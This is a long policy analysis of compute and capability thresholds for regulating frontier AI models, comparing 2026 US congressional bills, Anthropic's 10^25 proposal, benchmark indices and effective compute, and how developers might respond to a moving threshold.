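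One reply is to impose lighter duties at lower thresholds. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for official approval of frontier models in the United States, estimates that a model with the capabilities expected at 10^26 operations cost over $150 million in 2024 and would cost $1 million by 2028. It suggests several thresholds, with more scrutiny at each higher one. This would spare small developers most of the paperwork, but it fits poorly with the reason for lowering the threshold. If a $1 million model can help someone make a pathogen, it needs the same tests and security as the earlier $150 million model that could do the same.

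Scher and colleagues set limits that they expect few individuals to reach. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and training runs below 10^22 operations would not need permission. The technical body could also exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the main limit. But these limits can stay where they are only if the research ban works, and that ban would affect universities. By the draft's estimates, leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, while about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The ban could prevent professors from publishing better training methods even if they never train large models.

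The threshold may also need to fall less than the headline rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, compares the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run, from a 6-fold saving at 10^15 operations to a 26-fold saving at 3 × 10^16. At 10^16 operations, a decade of algorithmic progress may have amounted to a factor of only 20, compared with thousands at the frontier. If this pattern holds, small developers catch up more slowly than a constant threefold rate implies, and the threshold could fall more slowly as it approaches them.

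The experiments behind this result used at most 10^18 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the 10^23 that a university could use for a run. They also did not test better training data, which Ho suspects accounts for much of the recent progress and which may help small models as much as large ones. A regulator could test small models regularly and lower the threshold only when one of them reached the capability in question.

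## Bills before Congress: 10^25, 10^26 or a definition that moves

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the main bipartisan AI bill of 2026, would set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations that an official could raise but not lower. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. Anthropic wants a federal threshold of 10^25, and the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants a federal body to write a definition based on capabilities. Congress has enacted none of these proposals. The choice has become more important since the summer, because newer bills would let the government block a model's release, while the state laws mostly require developers to publish and report.

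### Two House texts with the same number

The proposed *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* set a threshold of 10^26 for general-purpose models and for models designed for fields such as biology or nuclear development. At least every two years, the Secretary of Commerce would have sent Congress any recommended changes to the definition, based on the dangers that models' capabilities posed. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal kept the number and gave the Secretary of Energy a similar role. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a new definition would have taken effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

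Obernolte and Trahan used 10^26 twice in 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft from June that also covers education, jobs and cybersecurity. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) followed in July and deals only with advanced models. Both count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, as California does, but they differ on which companies have duties and on who may change the number:

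| | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Lowest tier | Over $50 million revenue in the previous year | Any size |
| Second tier | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months |
| Third tier | None | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months |
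| Who can change the threshold | Congress | An Under Secretary of Commerce can raise it; only Congress can lower it |
| Review | Yearly from 2028 | At least every two years |

Under the June draft, a laboratory with no product would have no duties as a frontier developer, however large its models. The July bill would give it some duties: publishing a report on each new frontier model and notifying the government of critical safety incidents. But the higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so a company that spent $5 billion on training and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would not need the published risk framework and yearly audit required from the second tier up, or the continuing assessment by licensed outside experts required in the third.

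The July bill recalculates the two higher tiers every month from the previous 36 months, so a company whose spending falls can drop out of them. A company cannot leave the lowest tier once it has trained a single model above the threshold.

Both texts add together the figures of affiliated companies, but they define an affiliate as one controlled "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition leaves out a laboratory that its parent company owns directly. That is probably a drafting mistake, but if it stayed in the text, a rich company could keep its laboratory in a low tier.

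### A threshold that only goes up

The July bill instructs the Under Secretary to set the threshold at the level that best separates models posing catastrophic risk from those that do not. The factors to consider include advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason for a lower threshold. But the bill only grants the power to "increase" the threshold, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) uses the same word.

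If tests in 2028 showed that models trained with 4 × 10^25 operations can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the bill's own criteria would call for a threshold below that number, but the Under Secretary could only ask Congress to set one. It is also doubtful whether the Under Secretary could return the threshold to 10^26 after raising it to 10^27, even if a model below the new threshold proved dangerous. A careful official might therefore decline to raise it.

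The Under Secretary could also raise the dollar amounts in the revenue and spending tests, where the power to increase makes more sense. Inflation and growing AI budgets push more companies over a fixed dollar amount every year, even if their models are no more dangerous than before.

Increases would also come slowly. The reviews can be two years apart, and a new threshold takes effect at least 180 days after the final regulation. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they become 25 times larger in two years and more than double again during the 180 days.

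The threshold matters most in an emergency. The July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model under the bill, so the Secretary could not use this power against it even if it presented such a risk. The bill would also bar states from adding their own requirements on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting, which might prevent them from dealing with such models themselves.

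The June draft leaves the number to Congress. From 2028, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, would recommend new definitions every year. The draft's transparency duties would end three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. If the draft became law in early 2027, Congress would receive two or three sets of recommendations before deciding whether to renew the duties. An outdated threshold could not stay in force through congressional inaction, but the duties would end with it. The draft's limits on state laws would also last three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

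### Bills that could stop a release

Three stronger proposals had appeared by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not formally joined, with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so a state could cover models that a federal threshold missed.

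The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. In a licensing system like this, a company could release a dangerous model without approval if the threshold were too high, or have to delay a harmless one if it were too low. A wrong threshold in a transparency law does much less harm, usually resulting in a missing or unnecessary report.

The SAFE AI draft comes from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who had published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to frontier development, which include compute. If CAISI limited how fast the largest runs could grow, a threshold indexed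 to those runs would rise more slowly, and a fixed one would stay useful for longer.

Most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would start 18 months after enactment. If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, they would be 11 times larger by then, so any fixed threshold that looked right at the vote would already be that much further behind them.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would regulate AI systems based on their traits. In November, Reason magazine described the bill as outlawing superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Such a test does not go out of date when training gets cheaper, because it depends only on whether a system has the trait. But it is hard to choose traits that current products lack, and Reason argued that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

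### Anthropic's 10^25 and the objection to it

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed that federal law cover large developers' models trained with at least 10^25 operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked that number in a post on 17 October, when a bill he described as written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. He accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of the post.

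Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that a threshold of 10^25 operations would reach developers of systems much less capable than the leading models, which use about 10^27. It would also favour rich companies, he argued, because they can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small rivals that compete with cheaper, more specialised models.

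The arithmetic is about right. The published figures for GPT-6 Astra imply roughly 9 × 10^26 operations, which is 90 times Anthropic's number, and Grok 4 used about 50 times Anthropic's number. The inference from compute to capability is weaker, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about 10^25 operations and, by its developer's estimate, came within months of the leading models.

Sacks's point about cost is stronger. At the October 2026 transaction price for H100 chips, a 16-bit run of 10^25 operations costs about $19 million. If price-performance keeps improving by 49 per cent a year and rental prices fall accordingly, the same run will cost less than $6 million in three years. Without a size test, the threshold would cover many start-ups by then.

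### How far a size test helps

Anthropic's restriction to large developers is meant to prevent this, and how well it works depends on what "large" means. California measures revenue, while the FRONTIER Act's second tier also requires heavy spending on AI. Four invented companies show the difference:

| Company | Revenue last year | AI spending in 36 months | Largest model | 10^25, revenue over $500 million | 10^25, FRONTIER Act's second tier | 10^26, no size test |
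|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $10 million | $60 million | 1.2 × 10^25 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Established software company | $2 billion | $300 million | 2 × 10^25 | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Laboratory with no product | None | $4 billion | 3 × 10^26 | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| Leading developer with efficient methods | $20 billion | $30 billion | 8 × 10^25 | Covered | Covered | Exempt |

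Either size test protects start-ups, so the proposal resolves Sacks's objection for companies that stay small. It does less for established software companies. Many technology firms have revenue above $500 million, and a $19 million project is modest for them. A threshold of 10^25 combined with a revenue test could therefore cover much of Silicon Valley, as Sacks predicted, though not its start-ups.

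A spending test exempts such companies for longer, but not permanently. If the software company's AI budget grew 3.5-fold a year, as fast as the leaders' training costs, its 36-month total would pass $1 billion in about 11 months. If the budget doubled every year, this would take about 20 months. By then the company would be a serious AI developer, with a weaker claim to an exemption.

Both size tests miss the laboratory with no product, even though it trains the largest model of the four. Only the higher compute threshold, applied without a size test, covers it. If the FRONTIER Act's second tier had no revenue condition, it would cover the laboratory without also covering the start-up or the software company.

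### Whether a compute threshold protects small developers

In June 2026, Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit, who have both worked at OpenAI, argued over whether compute thresholds protect small developers. A threshold of 10^26 protects them today, because a run of that size costs about $192 million at the October price. It is also simple to use, because a company that has never rented that much computing knows it is exempt without hiring a lawyer. Under a test based on spending, the company would have to decide which of its costs count as AI development.

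A compute threshold exempts fewer small companies as computing gets cheaper, and this happens sooner at 10^25 than at 10^26. A test based on company size would still exempt a company that had not grown.

A compute threshold could also cover small companies that adapt other developers' models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which puts it below a federal threshold of 10^26 but above one of 10^25. If a law attributed the compute used in the original training to anyone who modified the model, a start-up that fine-tuned Llama for a few thousand dollars would become a covered developer under the lower threshold. The FRONTIER Act seems to avoid this, since it defines a frontier developer as an entity that has itself trained, or started to train, a model with enough computing power. The wording of that definition could matter more to small companies than whether the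 threshold is 10^25 or 10^26.

None of these protections helps the public if a small company trains a dangerous model. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 does not change this if the rule covers only large developers.

### Anthropic's disclosure

The strongest public evidence so far against a 10^26 threshold is Sam McCandlish's disclosure in early December that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less compute than that. McCandlish said some of these models had advanced the frontier, and argued that a threshold at that level misses powerful models. Obernolte had said the July bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. If McCandlish is right, the bill's lowest tier would cover Anthropic as a company as soon as one of its models crossed the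 threshold, but would not require reports on most of the models it sells.

McCandlish did not name the models, give their training totals or explain how Anthropic counted. Without the names, legislators cannot check which models advanced the frontier or by what measure, and a small model that was only the best at its price would be weak evidence about catastrophic risk. They also cannot tell whether the models' training totals are just below 10^26 or far below it. If the totals cluster around 9 × 10^25, a slightly lower threshold would cover the models, but if some are under 10^25, Anthropic's own proposal would miss them.

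The counting method could move a model across the threshold. Suppose a developer used 7 × 10^25 operations for a model's initial training, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 3 × 10^25 to generate private training data. The total is 9 × 10^25 without the data generation and 1.2 × 10^26 with it. The European guidelines would count the data generation, while the definitions in the two House texts do not mention it.

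Distillation matters even more, because some of the Claude models in question may have been trained on the outputs of a larger model that crossed 10^26. If so, Congress could keep the 10^26 threshold and count the larger model's training compute toward it, as the 2025 diffusion rule did. This would cover the distilled models without covering every other company that trains at 10^25.

Even taken at face value, the disclosure is better evidence that 10^26 is too high than that 10^25 is right. If a frontier capability takes 5 × 10^25 operations today and that requirement falls threefold a year, it will drop below 10^25 in about 18 months, or about eight months at Ho's tenfold rate. A law meant to catch a capability wherever it appears could therefore rely on Anthropic's number for a year or two.

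A 10^25 threshold would last longer in a law limited to large developers. These developers also gain from better algorithms, so they have a reason to keep training their best models with a lot of compute. Their leading models could stay above 10^25 for years, even as other developers reached the same capabilities with less compute.

A firm size test also makes the compute threshold less important. Once the law has identified a company by its AI spending, the threshold only has to exempt that company's minor models. Setting it too high is the worse mistake, because nobody would report on some of the most capable models in use, whereas setting it too low only adds a few unnecessary reports from a company that already has a compliance department. A threshold of 10^25 is therefore the better choice for companies that spend billions on AI. Without a size test, or with one based only on revenue,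 Sacks's objection is stronger.

### A definition written by a federal body

In August 2026, the Center for Data Innovation argued that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a strong technical basis and that the law should be based on capabilities instead. Under its proposal, Congress would direct CAISI to consult the private sector, write a definition based on the abilities relevant to catastrophic risk, and set up a process for updating it regularly.

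In its view, a definition that covers too much imposes a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk and blurs the line between exceptional models and ordinary capable ones, while one that covers too little lets dangerous models escape the rules meant for them. A compute threshold can make both mistakes at once. It suits reasoning models especially badly because they do much of their computing after training, when they answer questions.

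CAISI could respond to evidence such as McCandlish's without waiting for a new statute, and unlike the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary, it could widen the definition as well as narrow it. CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to let CAISI evaluate models before release. The federal government has also already singled out models without using a compute threshold. On 12 June, after Anthropic's Mythos reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities, an export control directive barred people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable.

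The proposal, however, calls for both a definition based on dangerous capabilities and a category that stays focused on a relatively small number of models. Both aims can be met while only the leading models have such capabilities. If 200 models could help someone build a weapon, CAISI would have to cover all 200 or decide that the ability no longer counted because it had become common. Unless Congress settled which aim takes priority, the agency would make that choice in what was presented as a technical update.

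Like any test of capabilities, the definition would also need a forecast or some other early signal for duties that apply during training.

The June draft would also make a capability-based definition harder to apply. It authorises $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, but it bars any government from using the information a company provides to CAISI to regulate the activity that the information concerns. Companies may be more willing to cooperate on those terms. But deciding whether a model is covered by a capability-based definition requires test results, and CAISI would often be unable to use the most useful ones.

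## What could serve as the measure of the frontier

An indexed threshold needs a number that an agency can calculate on a set date and defend in court. The simplest candidate is the amount of compute used in the largest training run. The alternatives measure capability: an index that combines many benchmarks, an estimate of the longest task a model can complete, or a government institute's own tests.

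### The largest training run

The compute record is rarely broken. Among models with numerical estimates in Epoch AI's data, only GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Grok-3 and Grok 4 have set a new record since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Based on the published figures, GPT-6 Astra would be the fifth. A threshold recalculated every quarter would usually have stayed the same. Compute also has no maximum, so it cannot saturate as a benchmark does when the best models answer nearly everything correctly.

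An index based on outside estimates of training compute would be least reliable for the leading models, which are the ones that define the frontier. Outsiders can sometimes infer a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, but Epoch AI does not use this method for reasoning models, because they get part of their performance from extra computation while answering. Most leading models are now reasoning models.

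Totals that developers had to declare would be more reliable, but a developer disputing its status in court would want to check the record holder's figure, which is a competitor's trade secret. An agency could have an independent auditor certify the figure and publish only the resulting threshold, but the developer would then have to trust the auditor.

### Compute leaders and capability leaders

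OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 is better at many tasks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that until about September 2024, most language models used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training, the initial training on text, as for post-training. New methods for reasoning models then made tripling the small post-training budget at least as useful as tripling the large pre-training one.

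In Epoch AI's rough illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new post-training methods, a model could match its performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could have applied the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments, data and time than it could spare while competitors were catching up.

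Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. If experiments are included, OpenAI probably used more compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. The usual legal measure therefore fell while OpenAI's effort to improve its models grew.

Other models fit the same pattern as GPT-5. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, although the compute used in the largest runs was growing fivefold a year. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

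The split matters for any threshold based on distance from the record. If the largest run is 10^27 FLOP, a threshold one order of magnitude below it is 10^26. Here is how that threshold would treat new models like four existing ones, using the compute estimates and capability scores in Epoch AI's data:

| Model | Released | Training compute | Capability score | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.1 | Yes |
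| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.4 | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 | No |

Grok 4, the only covered model, has the lowest score. The scores are too close to rank the models, since each has an interval of nine or ten points, but they give no reason to single out Grok 4. GPT-5 led Epoch AI's capability index for 61 days after its release and would have been exempt that whole time. The estimate of its compute is speculative, though, and Ho's comparison, which put GPT-5 at around a fifth of Grok 4's compute, would place it right on the threshold.

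Epoch AI expected the split to narrow, because developers could not keep multiplying post-training compute for long without increasing their total compute. The figure reported for GPT-6 Astra fits that prediction. But if most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed within 10^26, as McCandlish disclosed, there is still a clear gap between the two frontiers.

### One scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on a single scale even if they have taken different tests. It draws on more than 50 benchmarks and covers 168 models. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected result follows an S-shaped curve:

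expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. A statistical procedure finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the results. Epoch AI then sets the index's scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. When the index came out, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to doubling the length of task a model could complete.

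This design handles saturation fairly well. Epoch AI says single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, but the index can add harder ones and link them to the old scale through models tested on both. The best models' scores are still less certain than those of weaker models. The interval is about six points wide for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and about twelve for GPT-5.5 Pro, which led in June 2026.

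If a law had covered every model within five points of the leader in June 2026, the threshold would have been 156.29, because GPT-5.5 Pro led with 161.29. Claude Opus 4.7, at 156.31, would have been covered, and GPT-5.4, at 156.22, would have been exempt. Each of these scores has an uncertainty interval of about ten points, so a lawyer for Anthropic could easily have shown that the 0.09-point difference between the two models was meaningless.

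The lead also changes often. Seventeen models led the index between GPT-4 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, and some of these increases were within the margin of error.

Adding new results can shift the score of a model that nobody has retested, so a developer could acquire duties because Epoch AI tested somebody else's model. A statute could prevent this by fixing each score on a set date, but that score would then apply even if Epoch AI later corrected it.

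Epoch AI is a non-profit with 21 full-time staff (Epoch AI, 2026). It has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, which a frontier law would probably cover. It publishes its funding and conflicts of interest. Google DeepMind also funded the methods paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, although Epoch AI has full rights over the index. If a law gave the score direct legal force, a private organisation could change companies' duties by adding a benchmark to the index. An agency could instead run the index's public code on results it had checked, and adopt the outcome as its own decision.

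Some of those results come from developers, who may report only the flattering ones. Epoch AI adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards to limit this bias. It also warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively.

### An index that changes every few weeks

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, uses a simpler method. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests, in which office work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter. For example, FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, has a weight of 15 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 46 per cent of it, which contributed 6.9 points to the model's total score of 58 in October 2026.

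The weights given to the tests in an index can determine which model leads. That month Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by one point overall. It scored four percentage points higher on FrontierCode, while GPT-6 Astra scored four points higher on a set of scientific tasks with the same weight. If Artificial Analysis had moved all of FrontierCode's weight to the scientific tasks, the totals would have shifted by 1.2 points in GPT-6 Astra's favour, enough to erase the published lead.

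Language models also grade some of the answers. Artificial Analysis uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to grade the largest office-work test, so a company's legal status could depend partly on grades from its competitors' products. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that when it replaced several graders in August, scores rose slightly and the rankings largely held. When a single point separates the leaders, even a slight rise is enough to matter.

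To keep the index useful, Artificial Analysis replaces tests as models master them, and it published nine versions in 2026. The January version cut the top score from 73 to 50, as The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reports. The October version used only 40 of the 70 problems in a physics test, because seven leading models had solved the other 30 in every attempt. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 in September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026), and its successor scored 65 in November. The score fell because Artificial Analysis had made the test harder in between.

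When Artificial Analysis introduced the October version of its index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, went from three points behind the leader to 12 points behind (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A law covering models within ten points of the leader would have stopped covering it, although no model had changed. Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index, which tracks capability over time on a continuous scale and would suit a statute better.

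### A top-three rule in the autumn of 2026

A rule based on rank avoids the changing scale, but the ranks change too. These were the leading models on the Intelligence Index on three dates that autumn:

| Date | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| 18 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |

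Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) announced a new leader one day after the October version appeared, so GPT-6.1 Sol would have been covered for only one day. By 18 November, Artificial Analysis had published results for newer models from OpenAI and Google, and none of the three models from 28 October remained in the top three. If models lost their status when others overtook them, a developer would hardly have time to begin a risk assessment. If they kept it, the rule would have covered seven models after about three weeks.

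The leading companies changed much less than the leading models. When developers are ranked by their best model, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were the top three on all three dates. A rule based on this ranking would have covered the same three companies throughout, and they could have prepared for their duties.

Which developers a rule covers still depends on the choice of ranking. In the week to 15 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and its predecessor tied for first place on Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers and vote. Meta's Muse Wonder came next, followed by five Anthropic models, according to the Chinese news site ITHome (2026). A rule covering the top three developers on Arena would therefore have applied to Google, Meta and Anthropic, but not OpenAI. Less than two weeks later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's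 GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from areas such as chip design, biology and finance.

Arena measures what users like and lists new models only after enough votes, so it would be a poor choice for a safety law. GDPx and the Intelligence Index both try to measure useful ability, but they also give conflicting results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top models is shrinking, so such conflicts may become more common.

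### Time horizons

METR, a research group, measures a model's capability by how long the tasks it can complete take people. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating its success rate to the time people took. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent success rate.

Legislators would find this unit easier to understand than an index score. A statute could cover any model that completes eight-hour tasks half the time, or any model whose time horizon is at least a quarter of the leading model's.

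Time-horizon estimates are very uncertain, however. In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A threshold set at a quarter of that model's time horizon could have been anywhere between 27 minutes and about five hours.

Saturation makes the problem worse. To measure a model that can do a day's work, METR needs tasks that take people several days, and it has to pay people to do them. It has few tasks that long, so a handful of successes or failures can change the estimate greatly. METR is also a small non-profit that tests selected models, so the ranking of models changes when it publishes results, which may be long after a release. Software skill is weak evidence about whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

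### How much a model may compute before it answers

A capability score depends on how much computing the tester allows. At its lowest effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the Intelligence Index, one point below the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at its highest setting. At its highest setting, Opus scored 58 and led the ranking, but each task cost ten times as much. Epoch AI avoids choosing between effort settings by publishing one score per model, regardless of setting.

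For a law about catastrophic risk, testing models at their highest setting seems right, because a determined attacker would use it. But the cost rises quickly at the highest settings. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists an average of $26.54 and 44 minutes per task. A tester could raise the cost further by letting a model try each task a hundred times and keeping the best answer. A statute therefore has to set a budget, such as $100 per task, and the choice of budget can change which model leads.

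The same difficulty arises with systems of many agents, in which copies of a model divide up a job and check one another's work. The copies need no extra training, so the system has the same training compute as a single copy. In Artificial Analysis's office tasks, each model works alone, so the results show little about what a hundred copies could achieve together.

Some benchmark scores already reflect the work of more than one model. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 handed about 8 per cent of the tasks in the Intelligence Index to Claude Opus 4.8 because its safeguards blocked them. The resulting score reflects what customers get, but understates what Fable 5 could do without the safeguards.

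Testing whole systems would capture more of the risk, but it would raise the question of whom to regulate. If a start-up built the best system from another company's model, a capability rule could classify the start-up as a frontier developer even if it had done no training run of its own. It would be fairer to give the start-up duties for deploying the system and leave the duty to secure the weights with the company that holds them.

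### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public rankings omit models that developers do not release publicly. Claude Mythos 5 had no public release, so independent testers could not evaluate it. The more capable of the two OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face intrusion was also unreleased.

Limited access also makes the frontier ambiguous. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the Intelligence Index by four points but was unavailable to users, so Artificial Analysis (2026) named Claude Opus 4.8 the most intelligent available model. Google at first offered Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users. A law would have to specify whether such models count. Including them seems sensible, since a company can lose control of a model before selling it.

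If the leading model is secret, the threshold will be too low, just as it will be if a record training run goes unannounced. A public ranking would also omit the secret model. Using declared training compute avoids this omission, because a developer can report a training run whether or not it releases the model.

Developers could also report capability scores for internal models. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told Epoch AI that the company already uses the method behind the Capabilities Index on its own. But a regulator would need a way to check the scores.

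A government institute could measure the frontier. If the law gave it access to models, it could test them before release, keep its questions secret and measure the abilities that worry legislators, such as helping with biological weapons. Hobbhahn and colleagues' formula for Europe shows how the institute could turn its results into one score. A court could also review the institute's decision like any other act of government, which is harder to do with a company's leaderboard.

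The institute's scores would have the same statistical errors as anyone else's, and its questions would saturate too. When it replaces a test, it should run the old and new versions on the same models and publish how the threshold changes. A new model takes the lead about every seven weeks, so a unit the size of the Commission's, which has 36 people, would struggle to test every contender. A government could also press the institute to protect a national champion, so outsiders would need to see the rules for choosing and weighting tests, even if the questions stayed secret.

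### Effective compute

Effective compute is meant to be available early, like training compute, but to track capability more closely. It is a model's actual training compute multiplied by the gain in training efficiency since a reference date. If training methods have become three times as efficient since then, a run of 10^26 operations counts as 3 × 10^26.

In Epoch AI's illustration for GPT-4.5, a model that cost $22 million with the new methods would have matched one that cost $202 million with the old ones. The cheaper model would count as nine times smaller under a threshold based on actual compute, but the two would count as equal under one based on effective compute.

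The multiplier is hard to find. Ho's estimate for the whole industry ranges from twofold to fiftyfold a year, and each developer has secret methods. A regulator can work out a particular model's multiplier by testing the model and asking how much compute an older method would need for the same result, but by then the regulator has already measured the capability directly. Before training, only the developer can forecast the multiplier, based on small experiments that a regulator would have trouble checking.

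Companies once used effective compute to decide when to repeat their safety tests. In 2023, Anthropic's policy required new tests after a fourfold increase, and OpenAI's first framework required them after a twofold increase. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set time limits, because fine-tuning and better ways of using a model can improve it without much more compute.

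All three have since moved away from these multiples. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 requires tests for every frontier model it plans to release and for agent systems that substantially advance capabilities, including important internal ones. Google DeepMind's later framework calls for regular tests of its most powerful models. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 requires a risk report every three to six months, with further analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model.

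The companies' retreat from effective compute does not prove that the measure is unworkable, because they may have wanted looser commitments. But they knew their own methods best, and a regulator would have to apply the measure with much less information. A reporting timetable is easier to enforce, but the intervals must be short enough. At the pace of the past few years, three or four models could take the lead between reports six months apart.

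## How developers could respond to a moving line

A developer can stay below a fixed threshold by training with slightly less compute. Under an indexed threshold, its duties also depend on what rivals train, so it can wait for the threshold to rise or let another developer take the lead.

### Stopping just short

Suppose a law has a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a developer plans a run of 1.2 × 10^25. To stay below the threshold, it would have to cut the run by about 17 per cent. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, it would make up for that cut in about two months. A developer planning 5 × 10^25 would have to cut its run by four-fifths, which would take about 18 months to make up. A fixed threshold should therefore tempt mainly developers whose plans are just above it.

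Some companies stay just below a size limit to avoid the rules that apply above it. Many French labour rules start at 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen showed in 2016 that an unusually large number of French firms have exactly 49. The effect is weaker in social security records than in tax records, so part of it probably reflects what firms declared rather than how many people they employed. In the United States, banks with more than $10 billion in assets face a cap on debit card fees and an additional federal supervisor, and some have stayed just under that size.

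AI developers can adjust to a threshold more easily than banks because they choose the size of a training run in advance. But a bank can stay at $9.9 billion in assets for years and remain profitable, whereas a developer that keeps its training runs at one size while the largest grow fivefold a year will soon have to rely on better methods alone to keep up. Staying below the threshold is more attractive to a developer that never intended to build the most advanced models.

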